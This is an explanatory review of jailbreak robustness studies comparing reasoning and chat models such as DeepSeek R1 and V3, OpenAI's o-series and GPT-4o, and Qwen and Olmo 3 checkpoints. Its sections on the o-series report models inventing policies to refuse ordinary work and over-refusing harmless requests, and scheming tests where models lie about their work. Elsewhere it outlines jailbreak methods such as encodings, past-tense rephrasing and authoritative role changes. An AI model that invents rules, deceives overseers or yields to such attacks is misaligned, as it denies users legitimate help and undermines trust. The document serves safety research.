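Soon after R1's release, the general press reported on a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automated search for jailbreaks against each model. They counted an attack as successful if the search found any jailbreak that worked for that request. The attack success rate was 100% for R1 and, according to Fortune (2025), 26% for o1-preview, an early version of o1.

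Cisco suggests that DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought reasoning and distillation may have weakened R1's safety. The test cannot establish this, because it did not include V3. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, the other models came from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They differ from R1 in their base models, data, safety training and possibly external filters. R1 and o1-preview are both reasoning models, so reasoning as such does not explain the gap between R1's 100% attack success rate and o1-preview's 26%.

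V3 might well have scored close to 100% too. Its attack success rate in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* was only 6.5 points below R1's, and a search that continues until an attack succeeds tends to erase a gap of this size.

Chat models from different companies can differ in robustness even more than R1 and o1-preview do. Ying and colleagues found that the jailbreaks which worked on V3 almost every time in most categories worked on Hunyuan, another Chinese chat model, an average of 1.9% of the time.

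The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different figures, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones. It also reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights, which would exclude DeepSeek's external filter.

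The American group also included reasoning models, GPT-5 and gpt-oss, so this is another gap between developers. The test did not include the original V3.

DeepSeek's 2026 model, V4 Pro, refuses direct harmful requests much more reliably than R1 did. In *Security Stress Test*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that it refused every such request in their test, but that three kinds of attack succeeded in 98 to 100% of cases in every domain. CAISI has also evaluated V4 Pro, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives only capability and cost results.

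GLM-5.2, an open-weight reasoning model from another Chinese company, did better. For NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one against each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most malicious cyber requests, but it was less strict about biology, answering more sensitive questions than the American models did. CAISI judges GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it has evaluated.

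### Standing by a correct answer

Some researchers instead use "robustness" to mean a model's ability to stick to a correct answer when a user disputes it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models on factual multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it in eight further messages. The challenges included simple doubt, insults, appeals to expertise and suggestions of a wrong answer.

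The main score adds up the model's correct responses and gives earlier rounds more weight, so a model loses the most points by abandoning a correct answer early. Eight of the nine reasoning models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, the only chat model in the comparison. R1 was only narrowly among the eight (1.727 against 1.693, p = 0.046), and its average accuracy during the challenges was slightly lower than GPT-4o's (89.9% against 91.3%). R1 abandoned a correct answer at least once on 260 of 643 questions, compared with 30 of 621 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

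None of the questions was harmful, so these results do not measure whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests under pressure. A model could stick to a correct chemistry answer and still explain how to make a weapon. GPT-4o is also an imperfect baseline, because most of the models compared with it come from other companies and it answered fewer questions correctly to begin with. The reasoning models may stick to their answers more partly because they are better at the subject.

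### Why the results disagree

The studies of R1 and V3 count different things as attacks. Krishna and colleagues' test includes cross-site scripting, where no attacks on R1 succeeded. This contributes heavily to R1's good average, but writing web code is very different from answering a forbidden question. Three of the test's classes are jailbreak techniques in the usual sense: role-play, the suffix and the tree of attacks. Averaged over the 19 probes in those classes, the attack success rate is about 30% against R1 and about 23% against V3, which reverses the overall order. That result is closer to DeepSeek's finding, though the gap is much smaller than DeepSeek's 49.5 points.

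Results also depend on whether the attacks adapt to the model. A fixed collection such as WildGuard contains prompts written before the test, often with earlier chat models in mind. R1 may resist some of them only because it processes prompts differently. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for whatever works on the model being tested. NIST ran experiments on agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions divert an AI agent from its task, and concluded that evaluations need to adapt because a system that withstands known attacks may have other weaknesses. None of the four studies included a large adaptive test of both R1 and V3, which would be the most informative way to compare how well they resist a determined attacker.

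An average over many attacks measures how often a user who picks a jailbreak at random would succeed, while Cisco's search and CAISI's choice of the best of 30 measure how often someone who keeps the one that works would succeed. In Krishna and colleagues' results, the most effective class of jailbreak succeeded 81.5% of the time against R1 and 26.0% against V3. Someone free to choose the technique would therefore find R1 much easier to break, even though R1 did better on average across all 35 probes. V3's worst case may be higher than 26.0%, because that figure is an average over 17 role-play probes.

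A judge's score can also mix willingness with ability. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to deceive a simulated victim by spear phishing (fraud aimed at a particular person). R1 and V3 both made an attempt in every conversation, so they were equally willing, but an automatic grader rated R1's skill at manipulation 2.89 out of 5 and V3's 2.17. On AIR-Bench questions that both models answered unsafely, two reward models rated R1's answers as more helpful. Scores that reward detail, such as StrongREJECT's, are therefore biased against R1.

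This bias cannot explain every result against R1. In the direct HarmBench test, Llama-Guard gave only yes-or-no verdicts and still flagged R1 more often, although even a yes-or-no judge may pass a vague answer when it would flag a detailed version. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, NIST separately reports how often the model complies and how much relevant detail its responses contain. On malicious cyber requests, the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's responses, which a compliance rate alone would not have shown. The studies of R1 and V3 do not report both measures for their jailbreaks.

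## OpenAI's o-series against GPT-4o

In most of OpenAI's own tests, its o-series reasoning models resist jailbreaks better than its chat model GPT-4o, the reverse of what DeepSeek found for R1 and V3. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, o1 in December, o3-mini in January 2025, and o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. It taught these models its safety rules and rewarded them for obeying those rules, so their advantage over GPT-4o is not evidence that rewarding correct answers makes a model safer.

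### Known jailbreaks

OpenAI publishes its safety tests of a new model in a document called a system card. For the o1 cards of September and December 2024, OpenAI ran four sets of known jailbreaks on GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini, adding o1 in December:

- Production jailbreaks come from real ChatGPT data.
- Augmented examples apply public jailbreaks to requests from OpenAI's standard refusal test.
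- Human-sourced jailbreaks come from red teamers, people whose job is to provoke failures.
- StrongREJECT combines the benchmark's forbidden questions with common attacks from research papers.

OpenAI scores StrongREJECT with a measure called goodness@0.1. An automatic grader rates how bad each response is from 0 to 1, and the response's goodness is 1 minus that rating. For each forbidden question, OpenAI averages the goodness of the model's responses to only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques, then averages these results over all questions.

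Suppose a tester tries 20 techniques on one question. The model refuses 18 times (goodness 1), gives some help once (0.4) and gives nearly full help once (0.2). Its average goodness over all 20 is 0.93, but its goodness@0.1, which averages only the two worst responses, is 0.3. The measure approximates an attacker who tries many techniques and keeps the ones that work.

Both o1 cards show the scores in a bar chart. OpenAI describes the o1 family as significantly better than GPT-4o, especially on StrongREJECT. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) gives scores for three models as numbers, where 1 is perfectly safe:

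| Test set | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production jailbreaks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Augmented examples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT (goodness@0.1) | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o is at or near the maximum on three of the four sets, and o1-mini is slightly below it on two of those. The reasoning models' whole advantage comes from StrongREJECT, where the average badness under the most effective attacks is 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for o1-mini. The gaps in the 2024 charts may have been wider, because the January test used a newer version of GPT-4o and a set of human jailbreaks collected by the data company Scale.

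In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) compared o3 and o4-mini with o1 but left GPT-4o out of the jailbreak table. The three models scored about the same. On StrongREJECT, 97% of responses from o3 and o1 were safe, as were 96% of those from o4-mini. On human-sourced jailbreaks, the figures were 100% for o3, 99% for o4-mini and 97% for o1. These are simple percentages of safe responses and are not comparable with the earlier goodness@0.1 scores, so o1's 97% does not mean that it was far more robust than o1-mini, which scored 0.72 on the earlier metric.

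### Attackers who adapt

The reasoning models' advantage is less consistent when attackers can tailor their attacks to the model. For the September 2024 card, outside organizations used automated methods to turn requests a model had refused into ones it would answer. OpenAI reports that o1-preview resisted these attacks 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%, but gives no figure for GPT-4o.

OpenAI also made its models available in an online arena run by the security company Gray Swan, where people compete to jailbreak them. In the first round, OpenAI found o1 slightly easier to break than GPT-4o on violence and self-harm. The attack success rate for harmful text was 6% for o1 and about 3.5% for GPT-4o. The rates were 5% and 4% for combined images and text, and 5% and 6% for malicious code. On review, OpenAI found that o1 wrote longer and more detailed answers once jailbroken, so more of them crossed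 the severity threshold for a successful attack.

The second round, in January 2025, covered illicit advice, extremism, political persuasion and self-harm. This time o1 had the lowest attack success rate. OpenAI reports 1.9% for o1, 3.6% for o3-mini, 3.7% for o1-mini and 4.0% for GPT-4o. The topics and the definition of success had both changed, so the cause of o1's better result is unclear. The two small reasoning models were barely harder to break than GPT-4o, although their StrongREJECT scores were nearly twice as high.

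Red teamers also chatted with anonymous models side by side and judged which was less safe. OpenAI counted only conversations in which at least one response seemed unsafe. In the first test, the red teamers rated o1 safer than GPT-4o in 60% of conversations and GPT-4o safer in 28%, and the rest were ties. In the second, outside raters preferred both o1 and o3-mini to GPT-4o about 82% of the time.

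Part of this advantage came from refusing more often. In the second test, GPT-4o refused 34.2% of the red teamers' queries, o3-mini 56% and o1 63.5%. OpenAI notes that not all of the queries should have been refused. Where red teamers considered o1 less safe than GPT-4o, a common reason was again that o1 gave more detail in response to requests for dangerous advice.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI trained the o-series with a method it calls deliberative alignment. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe the method and attribute many jailbreaks to two limits of ordinary safety training. A chat model has to answer immediately, even when the request is complicated, and it has to infer the safety rules from labelled examples because it is not given the rules.

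OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training that proceeds as follows:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model prompts on sensitive topics along with the text of the relevant safety rules. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, then an answer.
3. A judge model that can also see the rules filters out poor examples.
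4. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. Since the prompts no longer contain the rules, the model has to learn what they say as well as how to reason with them.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to more prompts, and the judge scores its responses against the rules. The score serves as the reward.

People do not write or label any of the responses. In OpenAI's main example, a user encodes a request for help evading the police and adds instructions meant to make the model comply. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies the trick and recalls the rule against facilitating wrongdoing. It then refuses.

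In the last step, which Guan and colleagues call outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on a judge's verdict on safety rather than on a correct answer to a problem. R1-Zero received no such reward and R1 received it only briefly, so the contrast between R1 and the o-series partly reflects how much safety training each had.

Guan and colleagues ran ablations, which leave out part of the training, to find out what each stage contributes. They found that supervised fine-tuning gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and that reinforcement learning then refines this reasoning. Some of the o-series' resistance to jailbreaks therefore probably comes from imitating examples during supervised fine-tuning. But both stages use safety data, so the ablations compare two parts of safety training and do not measure the effect of rewards for correct answers.

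The model from step 1 would be a better control, since it can reason but has had no safety training. OpenAI tests similar models, which it calls "pre-mitigation", for dangerous capabilities, but leaves them out of its jailbreak tables. The pre-mitigation o3-mini would not be a clean control either, because OpenAI trained it not to refuse.

The o-series also doesn't show which of the two predictions about personas is right. In the terms of Marks and colleagues' account, deliberative alignment directly trains the Assistant to check requests against rules and refuse some of them. If o1 stays in that character under attack, the safety rewards are enough to explain it. Rewards for correct answers might have strengthened or weakened the character without changing the overall result.

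A change to GPT-4o gives a rough idea of what safety training can do for a model that does not reason. OpenAI had trained o1 to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank those from developers, and developers' messages outrank users'. After the o1 card appeared, it gave GPT-4o this training too. The table shows how often each model followed the right instruction:

| Test | GPT-4o, December 2024 | GPT-4o, January 2025 | o1 |
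|---|---|---|---|
| Developer against user | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| System against developer | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| System against user | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Tutor, rule in system message | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Tutor, rule in developer message | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

GPT-4o almost caught up with o1 on the first three tests. In the tutor tests, the model plays a mathematics tutor who must not give away an answer, and the user tries to trick it into revealing one. GPT-4o closed nearly half the gap with o1 when the rule was in the system message and about a quarter when it was in the developer message. It did not improve at protecting a password, and o1 stayed well ahead on that test.

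These tests suggest that some of o1's early advantage came from safety training that GPT-4o had not yet received. However, none of them involves harmful content, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in other ways over the same period.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so OpenAI also tests whether its models answer harmless requests. One of these tests, XSTest, consists of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The December 2024 card gives these results, where higher is better:

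| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, challenging set: safe | 0.713 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
| Toxic ChatGPT conversations: safe | 0.945 | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.980 |
| Harmless requests, XSTest: answered | 0.924 | 0.976 | 0.948 | 0.940 |
| Harmless requests, standard set: answered | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

On the challenging set, GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 28.7% of requests and o1 to 8%. The o1 model also answered slightly more of the harmless requests. OpenAI found a much larger gap on harmless prompts that combine text and images, where o1 answered 96% and GPT-4o 48%. On harmful prompts of this kind, o1 was slightly less safe than GPT-4o (0.96 against 0.99). Guan and colleagues conclude that the o1 models give fewer harmful answers and refuse fewer legitimate requests.

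Later results are less favourable. On XSTest, o3-mini scored 0.88, the same as the GPT-4o of January 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI tested whether its models would pass requests to an image generator, with all its safeguards running. With GPT-4o making the decision, 86% of harmless requests went through, compared with 55% for o3 and 64% for o4-mini. Safety rose only from 96% to 98%. OpenAI describes the models as performing "at parity", which is true of safety but not of how many harmless requests they allowed.

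A model that reasons about rules can also make up new ones. A monitor that OpenAI built to detect deception flagged 91 of about 102,000 responses because the model had made up a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one case, o1 refused to help with a study plan for a university application because its reasoning classed this as academic "doping". Such cases are rare, but they fit a criticism in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) that safety principles written only as detailed rules can make a model too strict or brittle.

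For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI kept the two training stages but changed the reward. Deliberative alignment rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. The newer method penalizes unsafe content by severity and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so a partial but safe answer can earn a reward.

### Objections to the comparison

GPT-4o and the o-series may have different base models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained by deliberative alignment to their base models. If that is right, some of the difference in jailbreak robustness between o1 and GPT-4o may come from pretraining.

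The choice of jailbreaks may also favour the reasoning models. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the test jailbreaks were essentially designed against models without this training. He expects new ones that target o1's chain of thought, and says OpenAI is fully aware of this. The automated attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini support the objection, since they succeeded far more often than results on the fixed sets would suggest.

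One of the September 2024 comparisons has the opposite problem. Human testers wrote their jailbreaks mainly against earlier versions of o1-preview and o1-mini, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts on o1-preview and GPT-4o. This should have favored GPT-4o, but o1-preview still did better in most policy areas. However, OpenAI kept training o1-preview while the testers worked, and may have fixed some of the weaknesses they found.

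OpenAI also ran some tests on versions of its models that it did not release. Red teamers worked with successive snapshots of o1, and both the arena round and the side-by-side test of o3-mini used a near-final version. OpenAI says that the released o3-mini uses the same base model, with small improvements from later training, and that its risk conclusions still hold. It ran the four jailbreak sets on the released o3-mini, so this limitation does not affect the StrongREJECT result.

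External filters also complicate the comparison, as they did in DeepSeek's test of o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI uses moderation models against the most serious content, but it does not specify in its system cards whether these were active during the jailbreak tests.

### The joint exercise with Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, relaxing some of their external safeguards for the tests. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compared OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and its chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both of which can run with or without reasoning.

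OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 StrongREJECT questions, each in about 20 variations. All four reasoning models were generally robust, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. The chat models often failed when an attacker rephrased a request as a question about the past, and were also vulnerable to simple encodings. Most of o3's failures involved encodings, translations into little-used languages or several techniques at once.

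OpenAI checked many of the grader's verdicts by hand and found frequent errors, especially where a model had redirected a request instead of refusing outright. It attributes most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models to these errors. It also found some errors in the grading of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but not enough to explain their lower scores.

In a tutor test like the one in the system cards, OpenAI's reasoning models again did better than its chat models. But Sonnet 4 did extremely well with reasoning turned off, and beat Opus 4 with reasoning turned on by a wide margin, so thinking before answering was not necessary for strong resistance.

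In the tutor test, every model resisted seven prompts that gave the tutor a far-fetched new role or an excuse to break the rules. The most effective prompts made believable changes to the role or setting, often with signs of authority or urgency. The most successful prompt, which worked on all but one model, was calm and matter-of-fact.

Reasoning models sometimes failed even after recognizing an attack. In one password test, Opus 4 identified the trick in its chain of thought and decided to reveal nothing, then gave the password away by repeating the user's message and its own reasoning. On tests of scheming, in which a model under pressure may break a promise or lie about its work, reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest and the lowest rates. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 invented fewer facts about real people than o3 and o4-mini.

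The clearest exception to the o-series' advantage was o4-mini in Anthropic's half of the exercise. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models in simulated scenarios, but that o4-mini, like GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated with misuse more often. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, the malicious prompts included some about terrorist attacks and biological weapons.

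OpenAI trained o4-mini with deliberative alignment, and the model had matched o1 on known jailbreaks four months earlier. Its result resembles o1-mini's under automated attack and those of o1-mini and o3-mini in the arena. All three small models did well on fixed sets of jailbreaks but much worse in at least one more open-ended test. Model size may therefore matter as well as reasoning, although red teamers found o3-mini about as safe as o1 in side-by-side conversations.

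With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a unified system that gives all users access to reasoning models, so GPT-4o is a less natural baseline for newer releases. OpenAI now lists o3 and o4-mini as no longer in production.

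## What reinforcement learning on correct answers does to refusals

Isolating the effect of rewards for correct answers requires testing the same model before and after that one training stage. Comparisons of R1 with V3, or o1 with GPT-4o, don't do this, but a few studies from 2025 and 2026 come close. In most of their comparisons, reinforcement learning on mathematics or code raised or lowered the rate of harmful responses by a few percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples alone did much more to weaken refusals.

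### The objective and its solution

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue mathematically that correctness rewards need not affect safety. They start from the usual objective of RLVR, the quantity that training tries to maximize:

expected correctness − β × (divergence from the starting model)

Expected correctness is the share of responses that the checker accepts. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement, so a smaller β lets the model change more to get more correct answers.

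Cho and colleagues then group possible responses into paths, which are broad patterns that a response can follow. They assume that each path r has a fixed chance of success, g(r), and a fixed chance of being safe, s(r). For any one prompt, the objective then has an exact solution:

new probability of r = old probability of r × exp(g(r)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To prove that this solution is optimal, Cho and colleagues rewrite the objective as β log Z minus β times the divergence between the model and the solution. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no other model can score higher.

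In this idealized picture, training adds no new paths. It multiplies the probability of each existing path by a factor that depends only on how often the path succeeds. Safety does not appear in the factor, so the safe rate can change only if safe paths succeed more or less often than unsafe ones. Writing w(r) for exp(g(r)/β),

change in safe rate = Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where the covariance and the mean are taken over the starting model's paths. The covariance is zero if safety and success are independent, positive if safe paths tend to succeed, and negative if unsafe ones do. Cho and colleagues present the formula as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their proof shows that it equals the change, so it also gives the direction. The same reasoning applies to any other trait of a response, such as its style.

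### A worked example

Suppose β is 1 and each path either always succeeds or always fails, and is either always safe or always unsafe. Successful paths then have a weight of exp(1), about 2.718, and failed paths a weight of 1.

If the starting model divides its responses equally among the four kinds of path, half of the responses are safe. Training makes successful paths more common, but half of those are safe too, so the safe rate stays at 50%.

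Now take a prompt where success and danger go together, such as a programming task whose working solutions are mostly usable as attacks. The starting model is again safe half of the time:

| Kind of path | Old share | Weight | Old share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful and safe | 0.1 | 2.718 | 0.272 | 14.6% |
| Successful and unsafe | 0.4 | 2.718 | 1.087 | 58.5% |
| Failed and safe | 0.4 | 1 | 0.400 | 21.5% |
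| Failed and unsafe | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 5.4% |

The safe rate falls from 50% to about 36%, even though the reward doesn't depend on safety. If the safe paths were the successful ones instead, the rate would rise to about 64%.

A smaller β makes the shift larger. As β approaches zero, failed paths disappear and the safe rate approaches the share of successful paths that are safe, which is 20% here. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter one. At those values the exact solution is almost at this limit, although real training stops well before reaching it. DeepSeek replaces the reference model every 400 steps, which loosens the constraint further because the weights can multiply again after each replacement.

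Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit for prompts where safety and success are not independent. The change in the safe rate cannot exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between the old and new models. In the cases that matter most, where β is very small and the model initially solves the problem no more than half of the time, this limit is at least 100 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out any change.

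### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem applies only to prompts in the training set, which does not normally include harmful requests. The objective averages both the reward and the divergence penalty over the training prompts, so it does not directly limit how the model's response to a request for a weapon may change.

Reinforcement learning on correct answers can change how a model responds to forbidden requests, even though no response to them earns a reward, because the same weights handle every prompt. An update that makes the model more persistent at mathematics might also make it more persistent at other tasks, including forbidden ones, and some models trained only by reinforcement learning do reason their way past their own refusals. Only experiments can show how far training generalizes in this way.

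### Before and after in the Qwen family

Cho and colleagues compared six pairs of Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR, and two pairs before and after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples. They gave each model 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, without jailbreaks, and used HarmBench's classifier as one of two judges. On average, the harmfulness rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.75 points after fine-tuning.

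The averages conceal a split between the models. The table combines the results from the five datasets, weighting each dataset by its number of prompts, which reproduces both averages. Rates are in percent, and changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 | −20.4 |
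| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.0 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5 | 15.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 | +34.3 |

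GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the algorithm DeepSeek used, and REINFORCE++ is an alternative. The average fall in the rate of harmful responses after RLVR comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics. It gave harmful responses to about 60% of the prompts before training, so it had few refusals to lose. In the other four pairs, the rate rose by an average of 2.4 points.

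Even the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is doubtful. On the largest dataset, I-BeaverTails, the HarmBench rate fell from 0.626 to 0.380 after training with REINFORCE++, but the score from a second judge, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 4, fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. HarmBench's classifier does not count vague or very short answers, so the model may have given less complete answers instead of refusing more often.

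The chat models are the better test of what happens to existing refusals. On I-BeaverTails, the harmfulness rate of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 0.099 to 0.157, or 58 more harmful responses per 1,000 prompts, which is too large a rise to be chance. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety because their test found no rise in the average over all pairs, but in that average a fall in one already unsafe model can cancel a rise in a safer one.

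RLVR still did far less harm to the 32B model than fine-tuning did, perhaps partly because it changed the model less. RLVR raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, only from 81.6% to 82.2%, and its AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one more problem out of 30. The fine-tuned models scored about 92 to 93% on MATH500 and 53 to 60% on AIME. R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 points during its training, so a run that gained one problem is weak evidence of how training on that scale affects refusals.

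### An audit with a less favourable result

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*. They compared chat models with reasoning models made by supervised fine-tuning, GRPO-style reinforcement learning or distillation. The models have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the tests cover safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgment, privacy, and questions about events after the models' training.

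In the toxicity test, the models continued about 1,200 offensive passages, and an automatic classifier rated the continuations. With neutral instructions, average toxicity was 17.72% for the chat models, 20.28% after distillation, 31.37% after reinforcement learning and 41.93% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning produced the largest rise in stereotyping. With neutral instructions, the rate of stereotyped responses rose from 4.91% for the chat models to 14.40% after reinforcement learning.

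The paper's most striking result is that safety scores on adversarial prompts from the HADES dataset fell from 80% to 20% after distillation. Kini and colleagues give no corresponding score for the models trained by reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence about imitating a reasoning model's outputs, not about rewarding correct answers.

Their results for reinforcement learning also include the effects of distillation. One of the three models in that group is DeepScaleR, whose developers applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen 1.5B. Kini and colleagues compare it with Qwen's original chat model, but they also tested the distilled model, which makes it possible to separate the two steps:

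| Rate, in percent | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | After distillation | After reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, instructions forbid it | 10.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 16.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Stereotyping, general jailbreak | 6.0 | 25.0 | 22.8 |

Almost all of the deterioration was present before the reinforcement learning started. Privacy is a partial exception. When earlier examples in the prompt encouraged the model to reveal personal details, the distilled model leaked them 40.0% of the time and DeepScaleR 50.5%, both well below the original chat model's 96.3%.

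DeepScaleR also accounts for nearly all of the average rise in stereotyping under neutral instructions. The three models in the reinforcement learning group averaged 14.40%. DeepScaleR's rate was 43.04%, and the other two scored 0% and 0.16%. DeepScaleR is a small model that had inherited the problem from its distilled parent.

The toxicity averages have a different weakness. The 17.72% baseline is the mean of five chat models, but each group of reasoning models corresponds to only some of those five. Comparing each reasoning model with its own baseline gives an average rise of 21.7 points for reinforcement learning, 18.0 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.3 for distillation. Reinforcement learning has the largest rise, but two of its three models are versions of Qwen3-4B that share a separately released chat model as their baseline. Each differs from that baseline by more than one training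 step, so their increases of 26 and 27 points cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning.

Toxicity and stereotyping are also imperfect stand-ins for refusal, because a model can become more offensive and less willing to answer at the same time. The fine-tuned models wrote more toxic text but refused 82.73% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.52% for the chat models.

### Starting from a base model

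DeepSeek did not publish a comparison of V3-Base and R1-Zero, but Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, provides a close equivalent. The institute released checkpoints from each stage of training, including several RL-Zero models made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model with different kinds of task.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. The table gives the percentage of final answers that a Claude model judged unsafe.

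| Model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| RL-Zero, general tasks | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| RL-Zero, mixture | 20.2 | 25.8 |

Training on mathematics lowered the unsafe rate by 3.9 points on one test and raised it by 3.8 on the other, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. This is close to what Cho and colleagues' theorem predicts if success at mathematics is unrelated to safety. Other tasks had much larger effects. Training on general tasks raised the unsafe rate by 17 and 24 points on the two tests, perhaps because rewarding useful answers to all kinds of requests makes a model more willing to answer any request. Training on instruction following lowered it by 29 and 22 points, a drop that Latif and colleagues do not explain.

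The comparison is limited because Latif and colleagues gave the base model its prompts as plain text and the others in a chat format, so some of the differences may come from the format. The base model, like V3-Base, also had little refusal training to lose.

### Jailbreaks at each stage of Olmo 3

The released Olmo 3 models come in a Think version, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct version, which does not. Each went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives safety scores after each stage, including under jailbreaks. These scores come closest to showing directly what reinforcement learning does to models that already refuse harmful requests.

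The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts, averaged over three runs, that each model resisted just before and just after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Think 7B: before | Think 7B: after | Think 32B: before | Think 32B: after | Instruct 7B: before | Instruct 7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 27.5 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| Do Anything Now | 19.6 | 23.4 | 15.6 | 20.2 | 82.9 | 75.2 |
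| JailbreakTrigger | 65.2 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 75.5 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 89.2 | 88.1 |
| HarmBench | 72.7 | 75.4 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 94.3 | 94.9 |

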